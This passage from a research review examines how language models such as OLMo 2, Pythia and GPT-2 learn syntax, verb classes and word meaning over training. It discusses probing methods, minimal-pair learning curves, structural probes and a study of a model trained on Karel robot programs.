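The feature studies used a few agreement tests, which reveal little about the rest of syntax. Matsuda and Asahara, in *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining*, covered much more syntax by testing whether the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 could analyse whole sentences at 24 stages of training. At each stage, they kept the model's weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. The model then wrote a table of each word's part of speech, its parent in the dependency tree and its relation to that parent. They did this separately for 33 languages.

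In English, the model first learned to label auxiliaries, determiners, pronouns and conjunctions such as "and". Verbs came next, followed by common nouns, adjectives and adverbs, and finally proper nouns and conjunctions such as "because". Among grammatical relations, it learned subjects and simple modifiers before objects, and most relations between clauses later. This resembles the order in BERT, where Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that learning levelled off first for function words and took longer for relations between clauses.

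Indirect objects ("her" in "gave her a book") and clauses that act as subjects ("what she said" in "what she said surprised me") stayed unreliable until late in training. Matsuda and Asahara report unstable curves for indirect objects in 30 of the 33 languages. But the adapter learns these labels from annotated sentences, and in seven of the languages, including German and Spanish, the training sentences contain no indirect objects under this label. The three languages with stable curves, Bulgarian, Latvian and Russian, are among the four with the most examples. For many languages, the instability may therefore be due more to the annotated data than to OLMo 2. Matsuda and Asahara accept that scarcity plays a part, but say it does not seem to fully explain cases such as Czech and Greek.

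The adapter probably contributes a good deal to the other scores as well. OLMo 2's training text was almost entirely English, yet the final model identified both the parent and the relation correctly for about 92 per cent of words in Czech, nearly the same as in English. The model must have learned much of this from the adapter training, which used several hundred thousand words of annotated Czech. Later checkpoints still scored higher with the same adapter training, so the original training also helped. The timing of the earliest gains is less certain, because the model could not reliably produce the table until step 1,000 to 2,000 (4 to 8 billion tokens).

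Minimal pairs avoid the problem of added training. In *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) plotted a learning curve for each of BLiMP's 67 sets, using six Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters and four much smaller models of their own. In the largest Pythia, average accuracy on most phenomena improved mainly in the first 4 to 5 per cent of training (by about step 7,000) and then stayed fairly level. By these averages, next-token models learn much of syntax early.

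Individual curves varied considerably around these averages. Across the Pythia models, 46 per cent of the curves rose quickly and levelled off, while 22 per cent either got worse or never settled. The share of these irregular curves was lower in the larger models, at 15 to 20 per cent. Even the largest models gave higher probability to the ungrammatical sentences in a few sets, including some on quantifiers and on questions in which a word such as "what" stands far from its usual position.

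Scores on sets that test the same phenomenon could also move in opposite directions, as they did for subject-verb agreement, mostly in the smaller models. Bunzeck and Zarrieß suggest that the models learn cues that help with one set and hurt with another, as Choshen and colleagues had proposed. Bunzeck and Zarrieß classified the curves partly by eye, so their percentages are approximate.

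## Verb classes and individual verbs in GPT-2

The early features in Pythia and OLMo mostly responded to particular words and endings, and features for broader categories came later. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, argue for the opposite order for verbs in GPT-2: the model learns what a class of verbs has in common before it learns what is particular to each verb. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, replied that programs with no representation of verb classes can produce the same result.

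### Two accounts of how children learn verbs

Linguists have long disagreed about how children learn which nouns and structures go with a verb. On the abstraction-first account, children start with general categories and use them to learn new verbs. On the exemplar-first account, they start by memorising particular uses of language they have heard (exemplars), and general patterns emerge later from many similar ones.

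Jian and Manning summarise evidence from studies of children for both accounts. Naigles found in 1990 that young children could interpret made-up verbs from the structure of the sentence alone. Bowerman recorded errors such as "you can't happy me", in which a child extends a pattern to a word that does not allow it. In support of the other account, Tomasello found that young children often use a verb only with nouns they have heard it with. Abbot-Smith and colleagues found that children learn even basic word order slowly.

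Some linguists have cited language models to support exemplar accounts. Ambridge argues that models with so many parameters could work by storing their training text. A fully trained model is a poor test of this because it has already learned a lot about both verb classes and individual verbs. Checkpoints saved during training can show which it learned first. Even a clear answer would show only that one way of learning is possible, not that children learn that way.

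### Four classes of verbs

The original GPT-2 has no public checkpoints, so Jian and Manning used replicas of its smallest version, which has 124 million parameters. Stanford CRFM (2021) trained these replicas by next-token prediction for 400,000 steps on OpenWebText. Jian and Manning examined 450 checkpoints from one run and confirmed the pattern across three runs with different starting weights.

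They chose four classes of verbs and collected sentences for each from Wikipedia.

| Class | Examples | Verbs | Sentences | What the next noun refers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dative | give, sell, grant | 35 | 1,841 | a recipient, as in "to the family" |
| Motion | go, walk, flee | 36 | 1,942 | a place, as in "to the airport" |
| Reciprocal | speak, meet, talk | 16 | 465 | another participant, as in "with the mayor" |
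| Spray-load | spray, load, smear | 16 | 404 | a substance, as in "with the paint" |

They cut each sentence off after "to the" or "with the" and recorded the probability that the model gave to every possible next token. For each verb, they averaged these probabilities over its N sentences:

P(x | verb) = (1/N) × Σ P(x | sentence i)

They then compared dative verbs with motion verbs, and reciprocal verbs with spray-load verbs, so that the preposition was always the same.

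### Jensen-Shannon divergence

To measure how much the predictions for two verbs differ, Jian and Manning used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is larger when the probability is spread over more words. The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical, because averaging them changes nothing, and reaches its maximum of log 2 (0.693 with natural logarithms) when they have no words in common.

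Suppose that only three nouns can follow "to the", with these invented probabilities:

| Verb | family | public | airport | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| give | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.943 |
| sell | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.898 |
| go | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.639 |

The average of the distributions for "give" and "go" is 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45, which has an entropy of 1.067, so their divergence is 1.067 − ½ (0.943 + 0.639) = 0.276. The same calculation gives 0.280 for "sell" and "go", but only 0.023 for "give" and "sell".

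Divergence does not require a list of correct nouns, and it starts near zero, so a rise shows when a change begins. Accuracy is harder to interpret this way because it can fall before it rises. But a divergence above zero shows only that the model treats two verbs differently, not that it predicts the right nouns for either.

To track what GPT-2 learned about individual verbs, Jian and Manning measured the average divergence between verbs of the same class. To track what it learned about classes, they used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of numbers. For "give", the first set contains its divergences from the other 34 dative verbs, and the second contains its divergences from the 36 motion verbs. If the divergences from motion verbs rank higher overall, with a p-value below 0.001, "give" counts as closer to its own class.

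### A lead of one checkpoint

Dative and motion verbs began to separate as classes 50 steps before verbs within a class began to diverge. The difference between the two classes was clear by step 300 and peaked at step 3,000. Reciprocal and spray-load verbs began to separate as classes at the same checkpoint at which verbs within a class began to diverge, and the difference between these classes peaked at step 1,000. Verbs within each of the four classes kept diverging until the end of training.

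The 50-step lead is the smallest the checkpoints could show. Stanford CRFM's published schedule lists a checkpoint every 50 steps between steps 100 and 2,000, so the true lead could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 100 steps. The tie for the other two classes may also be due to the test. With 16 verbs per class instead of about 35, the differences have to be more consistent to reach the same significance level, which could delay the measured onset for classes.

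Jian and Manning also followed four nouns through training. "Public" and "family" are typical recipients, and "airport" and "scene" are typical destinations. For each pair of verbs, they correlated the rise and fall of a noun's probability. The correlations stayed high for longer when both verbs typically take the noun. For example, the probability of "airport" changed in similar ways after different motion verbs until fairly late in training. This fits the idea that the model first learns something general about the whole class of verbs, such as that a place comes next.

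However, the model may not have been responding to the verbs. Dative sentences usually have an object before the preposition, as in "gave away free burritos to the", whereas many motion sentences do not, as in "goes to the". Spray-load and reciprocal sentences differ in the same way. A model could tell the classes apart by whether a noun or a verb comes before "to", without having learned anything about "give" or "go". Houghton and Kapatsinski avoided this problem when they checked how a different model treats the dative and motion verbs at the start of training, by putting every verb into the frame "They … to the". Repeating the GPT-2 experiment with such a frame would show how much of the early separation depends on the verbs themselves.

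### The count-based baseline

The order could also have come from the training text. To test this, Jian and Manning built a baseline that only counts words. For each verb, it counted the words that appeared within the next ten tokens in OpenWebText, excluding very common words such as determiners. They added 0.5 to every count so that no word had a probability of zero, and calculated the same divergences as the baseline processed more text.

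The baseline showed the opposite order to GPT-2. Dative verbs first moved apart, as each accumulated its own small set of words, and then moved closer together as these sets began to overlap. The divergences between classes became larger than those within them only after that. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction that a learner based on stored examples lacks. This inference holds only if such learners generally distinguish individual verbs before verb classes.

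### Memorisers that learn classes first

Houghton and Kapatsinski tested that requirement with two simulated learners that memorise each verb separately. Neither learner represents classes, and what it learns about "give" doesn't affect its predictions for "sell". The simulated data had 35 verbs in one class, 36 in the other and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb had 50 preferred words, some shared by all verbs, some shared by its class and the rest specific to that verb.

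The first learner has no random noise. It moves in a straight line from giving every word the same probability to the verb's true distribution:

estimate = (1 − α) × uniform distribution + α × true distribution

Here α rises from 0 to 1 as learning proceeds. Houghton and Kapatsinski dated the onset for classes to the first step where at least 10 per cent of verbs passed the Mann-Whitney test. They dated the onset for individual verbs to the point where the average divergence within classes rose above 0.01 and stayed there for three steps. Classes came first in 85 per cent of 5,400 runs, individual verbs came first in 12 per cent, and neither onset occurred in the remaining 3 per cent. Individual verbs mostly came first when the classes differed little and the strength of the word preferences varied a lot.

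The two criteria explain the result. The following table applies the learner's formula to the invented probabilities for "give", "sell" and "go".

| α | give and sell | give and go | sell and go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 0.7 | 0.012 | 0.131 | 0.134 |
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.276 | 0.280 |

At α = 0.2, "give" is about ten times as far from "go" as from "sell". The Mann-Whitney test depends only on which divergences are larger, so with enough verbs it would detect the two classes here, although all the divergences are tiny. The criterion for individual verbs is an absolute threshold of 0.01. The divergence between "give" and "sell" is only a tenth of that at α = 0.2 and does not reach it until α is about 0.64, even though the learner acquires both kinds of information at the same rate.

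The second learner counts words one at a time, like the baseline, and estimates

p(word | verb) = (count + k) / (n + k × V)

where n is the number of words observed after the verb and V is the size of the vocabulary. Adding k to each count has the same effect as starting with k imaginary observations of every word. A small k makes the learner sensitive to each new word, and a large k makes it cautious.

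Suppose two verbs of the same class have each appeared once, followed by different words. With V = 1,000 and k = 0.01, the learner gives each observed word a probability of about 0.092, and the divergence between the verbs is 0.059, well above the threshold of 0.01. With k = 1, the probability of the observed word rises only from 0.001 to 0.002, and the divergence is about 0.0002. Chance differences in the first few observations then have little effect, so consistent differences between the classes can emerge first.

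The simulations followed this pattern:

| k | Classes first | Individual verbs first | Tie | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | under 1% | 1–2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 17% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 10% | 3% |

The learner memorised in every case, but the order reversed as k grew. When some verbs were much more frequent than others, as in real text, the reversal required a k of about 3 to 5.

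### How far the reply goes

Verb classes appear before individual verbs in GPT-2, but the simulations undermine the argument that this order reflects a bias towards abstraction. Houghton and Kapatsinski acknowledge that the simulations do not show that GPT-2 memorises. Unlike the simulated learners, GPT-2 uses the same weights for all verbs, so training on "give" can change its predictions for "sell".

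They suggest that Transformers may behave like cautious learners because the models combine evidence from a single word with evidence from similar words. They add that a model need not represent the class separately to do this. What a model learns about "give" includes the nouns it shares with "sell", so knowledge of the verb and knowledge of its class may not be separate things that a model could learn one after the other.

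The simulations also use somewhat different criteria from the original experiment. Jian and Manning read the onsets for verb classes off graphs, without fixed thresholds, so Houghton and Kapatsinski had to choose thresholds themselves. They tried 25 combinations on one representative case for each order, and the order never changed.

It is less clear that they have explained the baseline. If its counts covered GPT-2's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, adding 0.5 to each would amount to about 25,000 imaginary observations per verb. In the simulations, 1,000 imaginary observations were usually enough for classes to come before individual verbs, yet in the baseline individual verbs came first. Some of the many differences between real text and the simulated data may matter more than the smoothing.

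Houghton and Kapatsinski write that they could not compare their thresholds with the GPT-2 results because the intermediate checkpoints are not public. However, Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* page offers the checkpoints of all five small GPT-2 runs, so researchers could apply the same criteria to GPT-2 and to the simulated learners.

A stronger test would use new verbs, as Naigles did with children. Researchers could teach each checkpoint a made-up verb in one type of sentence, then test whether it predicts suitable nouns in another. A learner with verb classes could do this by using what it knows about similar verbs, but one that stores each verb separately would have no basis for the prediction.

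### From transitivity to relative clauses

In a second experiment, Jian and Manning used the same measure to study the order in which GPT-2 learns different constructions. They applied it to two kinds of syntax. The first was transitivity, or whether a verb takes an object. They compared the model's predictions after pairs from BLiMP such as "The truck hadn't astounded" and "The truck hadn't fallen", where only "astounded" needs an object.

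The second was the relative clause. In "The person that they sold the land to", the person is the buyer, so no other buyer should follow "to". In "The person thinks that they sold the land to", the buyer is still missing, so a noun phrase should come next. Jian and Manning built pairs like this for dative and reciprocal verbs. They dated the onset for each verb to the step after which its divergence stayed at least 0.01 above its average at the start of training.

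| Construction | What the model has to distinguish | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | verbs with and without an object | before step 100 |
| Verb classes | recipients from places, participants from substances | after step 100 |
| Relative clauses, reciprocal verbs | whether an earlier noun fills the place after "with" | median step 950 |
| Relative clauses, dative verbs | whether an earlier noun fills the place after "to" | median step 1,900 |

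The order was the same in all three runs, and syntax did not all come before meaning. GPT-2 began to distinguish whether the next noun was a recipient or a destination, which is part of who did what to whom, after it learned one kind of syntax and before it learned another. It also learned relative clauses at different times for the two classes of verbs.

The learning order also runs from short distances between words to long ones. Transitivity affects the word right after the verb, so a bigram model could capture much of it. In "goes to the airport", the verb is three words before the noun, and in a relative clause "the person" may be much further back. The order may therefore partly reflect the shift from shorter to longer contexts that Michaelov and colleagues found with n-grams.

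The sentences with and without relative clauses seemed to diverge at the start of training, long before the onsets in the table. Jian and Manning traced this to the word "thinks", which occurred only in the sentences without relative clauses. When they alternated between nine verbs, such as "believes" and "claims", the early spike in divergence disappeared. A divergence can therefore reflect a particular word instead of the structure that the sentences are meant to test.

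Houghton and Kapatsinski's objection concerns comparing a rank test with an absolute threshold, so it does not refute this sequence of constructions, which appears in a single measure, the average divergence. Thresholds could still somewhat affect the order, since a construction that leads to very different predictions will cross a given level sooner than one with subtler effects. But the onsets range from under 100 steps to almost 2,000, which would be a large gap to explain this way.

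### A similar order in 48 smaller-scale runs

An earlier study, *Language acquisition* (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023), found a similar order but a different pattern of learning. Evanson and colleagues trained 48 GPT-2 models by next-token prediction on a small collection of Wikipedia articles, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data. Every 100 steps, they tested the models on 96 sets of minimal pairs, mostly from BLiMP.

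All the models ended up above chance on 64 of the sets. To compare the order of learning, Evanson and colleagues ranked the sets for each model by when it reached 90 per cent of its final accuracy on them. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.74, so the order was largely consistent.

They then compared three of the tests with the speech of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 to 71 months. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions with words such as "what", and finally relative clauses. The tests measured subject-verb agreement in these three structures. In 46 of the 48 models, accuracy passed 55 per cent in the same order as the children began producing the structures. If the order were random, about eight models would match.

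Two findings weaken this agreement. On the relative clause test, the models did no better than chance when a nearby noun differed in number from the subject. They passed the test overall by using shortcuts that work when the two nouns have the same number. The order of learning also changed when Evanson and colleagues counted a skill as learned at 90 per cent of its final accuracy instead of at a fixed 55 per cent. By that criterion, subject-verb agreement in simple sentences was one of the last skills the models learned. The researchers suggest that low final scores distort the 90 per cent criterion.

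Jian and Manning found a separate onset for each construction, whereas Evanson and colleagues concluded that the models learn everything in parallel, at different speeds. Their main evidence is that accuracy rose on 95 per cent of the tests within the first 300 steps. But these steps cover only about 2.5 million tokens, and by that point Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 models had learned little beyond the most common tokens. The early gains are therefore more likely to come from word frequency than from grammar. Evanson and colleagues also found that their models favoured plural verbs at first, which raised accuracy on some sentences and lowered it on others.

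### Frequency as a rival explanation

Neither study establishes why models learn the constructions in this order. One possibility is that complex structures depend on simpler ones, as some theories of child language propose. Another is that models learn common constructions sooner. Almost every sentence provides evidence about whether a verb takes an object, but few contain a relative clause that ends in a preposition. Jian and Manning accept that frequency could explain the order they found, and Evanson and colleagues make the same point about theirs.

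Frequency could also affect the comparison with children. The researchers who recorded the children counted a structure as learned if it occurred in a speech sample, and these samples averaged 151 utterances. A child might know how to form relative clauses and still not use one in so short a sample.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by training models on text in which relative clauses are as common as simple sentences. If relative clauses still came last, frequency alone could not explain the order. Researchers would still need to test the effect of distance, because a relative clause usually puts more words between the related parts of the sentence.

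## One probe for word meaning and sentence structure

The dispute over verbs in GPT-2 arose partly because the original experiment used one criterion for classes of verbs and another for individual verbs. Comparisons of syntax with meaning usually have a similar weakness. For example, the topic and inference probes applied to BERT differ from the part-of-speech probe in their labels and difficulty. One research group has tried to reduce this problem by using the same method, the structural probe, for speech sounds, noun meanings and sentence structure.

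### Distances in a tree and distances between vectors

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) developed the method to test whether word vectors contain a sentence's whole dependency tree. It relies on being able to rebuild a tree from the number of links between each pair of words. In "The dog never barks", "The" depends on "dog", while "dog" and "never" both depend on "barks". "The" is therefore one link from "dog", two from "barks" and three from "never".

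The probe is a matrix B that maps each word's vector h into a new space. There, the squared distance between two words should equal the number of links between them:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

Training adjusts only B, and uses the same B for every sentence. It minimises the average absolute difference between the two sides over all pairs of words in a collection of annotated sentences.

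B would fit the example perfectly if it sent "barks" to the point (0, 0, 0), "dog" to (1, 0, 0), "The" to (1, 1, 0) and "never" to (0, 0, 1). "The" and "never" then differ by 1 in all three coordinates, so their squared distance is 3. The table compares these distances with those in a chain that links each word to the next.

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance | Links in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
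| The, dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog, barks | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| never, barks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The, barks | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| dog, never | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The, never | 3 | 3 | 2 |

*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes how to place the points. The top word of the tree goes at the origin, and every other word goes one unit away from its parent, in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier steps. This works for any tree and needs one dimension fewer than there are words. Unsquared distances would not work for every tree, because a word with three neighbours would have to lie exactly halfway between each pair of them, which is impossible.

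A real probe's distances are approximate. To recover a tree from them, researchers connect the closest words first and skip any link that would close a loop. They can then count the share of correct links, or calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and true distances. A moderate score on either measure is weak evidence of syntax. The chain in the example has two of the three correct links and a rank correlation of 0.43 across the six pairs, even though it fails to connect the verb to its subject.

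On newspaper sentences, the probe reached a correlation of 0.87 with BERT-large, a masked model, and recovered 82 per cent of the links. The chain scored 0.58 and 49 per cent. A stronger baseline, which passed context-free word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, scored 0.73 and 60 per cent, so much of the score does not depend on what a model has learned about syntax. Hewitt and Manning also found that the new space needed only 64 to 128 dimensions, compared with 1,024 for BERT-large's vectors.

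### From sentence trees to a graph of nouns

The probe can be used with any set of items that have known distances between them. WordNet, for example, links each noun sense to more general ones. The path from "cat" to "dog" has four links, going up through "feline" to "carnivore" and down through "canine". Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, applied the structural probe to BERT-large and found best correlations of 0.82 for WordNet distances and 0.84 for distances in dependency trees. When they trained a version of the probe on both tasks together, it used separate dimensions for each.

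In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to next-token models and to speech. For text, they used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion. For speech, they used versions of wav2vec 2.0, which learns to recover masked segments of its own encoding of an audio recording, an objective closer to masked language modelling than to next-token prediction.

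Orhan and colleagues probed three kinds of structure. For speech sounds, the distance between two vowels was the number of articulatory features, such as tongue position, in which they differ. For word meaning, it was the number of WordNet links between two nouns. The nouns came from a set of 35,352 noun senses paired with words, and the test nouns did not occur in the probe's training data. The researchers left out other word classes because a probe could score well just by telling nouns from verbs. For syntax, they used the dependency trees of English sentences from the web. A speech synthesiser produced audio versions of the words and sentences for wav2vec 2.0.

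The table gives the correlations at each model's best layer.

| Model | Objective | Word meaning | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, 94 million parameters | masked speech | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | next-token | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | next-token | 0.41 | 0.82 |

Wav2vec 2.0 scored 0.75 on vowels, up from 0.2 before training. The text models have no vowel score because they receive tokens instead of sounds.

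The probe's scores for syntax and word meaning are not directly comparable. A sentence contains at most a few dozen words, and simply linking each word to its neighbours already gives a correlation of about 0.58. The WordNet graph covers tens of thousands of nouns and offers no comparable shortcut. WordNet distance is also a debatable standard because, as Orhan and colleagues point out, a model may not need to represent the distance between "dog" and "river" as precisely as the one between "dog" and "cat". They also tried a probe that only has to place linked items closer together than unlinked ones, and found similar learning curves.

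Scores for word meaning also depend heavily on the test. Limisiewicz and Mareček reported a score of 0.82 for BERT-large, twice the best score for Llama 2, a much larger model. They took their nouns and verbs from ordinary sentences, so many of the test words had probably also appeared in the probe's training data. Within the Pythia family, the word-meaning score rose with model size, from 0.12 in the smallest model to 0.29 in the largest, while the syntax score soon levelled off.

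### Music, French and a chain of neighbours

To find out how much of the speech models' scores came from sound alone, Orhan and colleagues also tested wav2vec 2.0 models trained on music, environmental sounds or French. Models trained on English generally did much better than these controls on vowels, but they did hardly any better on word meaning.

| Size of wav2vec 2.0 | Control model | Control's word-meaning score | English model's score |
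|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | music | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 94 million | music | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 315 million | French | 0.13 | 0.15 |

A model trained only on music has no information about what English nouns mean, but it can detect that "dog" and "hunting dog" contain the same sounds, and these nouns are also close together in WordNet. Orhan and colleagues conclude that most of the speech models' word-meaning score comes from such acoustic similarities. The English model also learned something beyond them, because it grouped nouns better than the controls did in 167 of 187 large WordNet categories.

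Text models could use a similar shortcut, since the two names also share a token. The models' scores were highest in the middle layers, so the initial token vectors cannot fully explain them. But the middle layers combine those same tokens, so the shared token could still help there. A test limited to one-word names would show how much it contributes.

The control models also got fairly high scores for syntax. To explain this, Orhan and colleagues compared each model's distances with both the dependency tree and a chain of neighbouring words. The controls' distances matched both about equally well, but those of the speech models trained on English matched the tree better, so these models represent some sentence structure beyond word order.

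The distance between words still affects the results for text models. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested structural probes on two next-token models, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B, and on BERT-large. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", adverbs between the subject and the verb made the probe much less likely to link them. A distance of three words lowered its accuracy by about 40 percentage points. For the most deeply embedded links in ordinary text, the probe did about as well as the model's vectors without any mapping. Overall, it was still much more accurate than the chain.

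In studies of training, an average score can rise early because a model has learned to connect neighbouring words, so the rise is little evidence that it has learned longer links. Orhan and colleagues report only average scores, without separating simple structures from complex ones.

### The order of learning in the speech model

Orhan and colleagues write in their abstract that both speech and text models successively build representations of speech sounds, words and syntax. Their evidence for text models is weaker than this suggests. They plot how Pythia's scores for word meaning and syntax change during training, but they analyze the order of learning only in wav2vec 2.0, a speech model with 94 million parameters.

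In that model, vowel structure emerged first, followed by part of the noun structure and then syntax. The researchers report that each stage took about ten times as much training data as the one before. Elsewhere, they date the emergence of vowel structure to about 90,000 training steps, or a billion spoken words including repetitions. Their longest runs lasted 400,000 steps, too few for two more tenfold increases, so they must have defined emergence differently in the two analyses.

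To compare when the model learned each property, Orhan and colleagues rescaled each fitted curve to run from 0 to 1. On this scale, a word-meaning score that levels off near 0.1 looks as complete as a syntax score that climbs to 0.76. The word-meaning curve may rise early simply because the model quickly learns which words sound alike. The researchers acknowledge that meaning only partly emerges in the speech model and describe the order of syntax and word meaning as unresolved.

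They also tested whether broad categories of meaning form before narrow ones, as earlier work on simpler networks had predicted. The size of a category did not predict when it emerged. For example, the model did not separate rodents from primates before it separated dogs from cats. This is only weak evidence against a strict progression from general to specific meanings, because the speech model's scores depend so much on sound.

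### Sentences made of nonsense words

A syntactic probe can also use meaning as a shortcut. If a sentence mentions a dog, a cat and barking, a probe could link "dog" to "barks" because dogs bark, without identifying the subject. To test for this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary English sentences and tested them on sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". Made-up words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so "The dog never barks" might become "The brisp never florks". The replacements had the same grammatical form as the originals, so the trees stayed the same. A probe that relied only on syntax should have done equally well on both versions.

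All the models did worse on the nonsense sentences. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used the structural probe and a second probe that learns to recover the correct links directly. With the second probe, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that used only context-free word vectors and word positions.

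The structural probe reduced the models' advantage over a baseline that ignored the words and predicted the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2, the only next-token model of the three, fell to 0.580, slightly below the chain's 0.584.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax, because the probes may have learned to use cues that are missing from the nonsense sentences. Made-up words also remove more than meaning, since a model that has never encountered "brisp" has less information about whether it is a noun or a verb.

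In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023), Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues avoided this problem by using real words. They replaced each content word with another that occurs elsewhere in the same grammatical context, which produces mostly grammatical sentences that make no sense. With multilingual BERT, the probe attached 74.2 per cent of words to the correct parent in the original English sentences, and only 3.8 points fewer in the nonsense ones. With mGPT, a multilingual next-token model, the share fell 5.5 points from 58.9 per cent. The largest fall was 12.6 points, for mGPT in Arabic.

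These drops are not directly comparable with the 15.4-point drop above, because the probes and models differ. But they suggest that unfamiliar words caused much of that larger drop, and that most of what syntactic probes detect does not depend on a sentence making sense. The next-token models generally lost more than the masked ones, which Arps and colleagues attribute to next-token models having no access to later words.

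Even a modest reliance on meaning makes it harder to tell whether a model learns syntax or word meaning first. As the model learns which nouns and verbs go together, its score on a syntactic probe can rise without any improvement in its syntax, which could make syntax appear to develop alongside word meaning or after it. The nonsense tests used only finished models, so they don't show how the size of this effect changes during training. Running ordinary and nonsense sentences through the same checkpoints would help to measure it. If the correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.80 on ordinary sentences but stayed at 0.65 on nonsense ones, the gain would be poor evidence that the model had learned more syntax.

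## A model trained on programs that comes to represent what they do

A model can place "dog" near "cat" in its vector space without anything that connects either word to an animal. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that text alone cannot supply this connection. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, chiefly what the speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that a language model cannot learn meaning from its training data, however much text there is, because the data contain only form.

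They illustrate this with two English speakers on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies so well that it can impersonate that speaker in small talk. But when a bear chases the other speaker, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer because it has never linked the word "stick" to an object. Current chatbots answer such questions sensibly, but many also learn from human ratings and images, so their success doesn't directly test the argument.

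Bender and Koller's second example is easier to test. A model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any examples of inputs and outputs, and then has to execute a program. They take a program's meaning to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, which the model has never observed. They concede that real code includes unit tests and that a model could conceivably learn meaning from these, since they pair inputs with expected outputs. But they say that its developer would first have to equip it to identify and interpret the tests.

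### Programs for a robot

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a next-token model on programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles and markers. Their version has five instructions: move, turnLeft, turnRight, putMarker and pickMarker. It has no loops or conditions, so each instruction leads to exactly one new state.

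They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions and ran each one on five random starting grids. Each training text consists of the five pairs of starting and final grids, with one token per square, followed by the program. The text implies the intermediate grids but does not show them, so a model that represents them has worked them out.

The researchers trained a Transformer with 350 million parameters from random weights on about 2.5 billion tokens. To test it, they gave it new sets of five pairs of starting and final grids and had it write a program for each set, taking the most probable instruction at each step. A program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into their final grids. By the end of training, 92.4 per cent of the programs were correct.

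Jin and Rinard divide the training run into three phases.

| Phase | Part of training | Programs the model writes | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | first 50% | highly repetitive | about 10% |
| Syntax acquisition | 50% to 75% | increasingly varied | rises from 10% to 25% |
| Semantics acquisition | last 25% | about as varied as before | rises from 25% to over 90% |

The name of the middle phase is misleading because the model's programs were grammatical from the start. Any sequence of the five instructions is a valid program, and Jin and Rinard allowed the model to write only those instructions. During this phase, its programs became more varied and it got better at predicting the original programs. That is closer to learning surface statistics than to learning sentence structure, so the phases are weak evidence that models learn syntax before semantics.

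The sharp rise in correct programs may also reflect gradual learning. The model's predictions of the original programs improved at about the same rate in the last two phases. If a program needs eight correct instructions and the chance of getting each one right rises from 84 to 99 per cent, the share of correct programs rises from 25 to 92 per cent.

### Reading the robot's state from the model

Every 4,000 steps, Jin and Rinard recorded the model's vectors while it wrote programs, and averaged them over the layers. They trained a linear probe and two nonlinear ones, with one and two hidden layers, to predict three things: the direction the robot faces, its position relative to the start, and whether it faces an obstacle. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies:

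score = (direction × position × obstacle)^(1/3)

For example, accuracies of 87.1, 74.9 and 80.4 per cent give a score of 80.6.

During babbling, the scores were noisy and sometimes high. At one point the model answered every task with nine pickMarker instructions, which don't move the robot, and a probe can easily learn that the robot stays in place. The scores were lowest in the syntax phase, as the programs became more varied, and then rose steadily in the semantics phase. In the second half of training they closely followed the share of correct programs, with an R² of 0.90 for the linear probe.

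At the end of training, the linear probe scored 63.2, the probe with one hidden layer 79.1 and the probe with two 82.3. These scores are for the state after the instruction the model is about to write, so the probes also have to anticipate that instruction. For the state after the instructions already written, they scored 64.4, 83.6 and 85.6.

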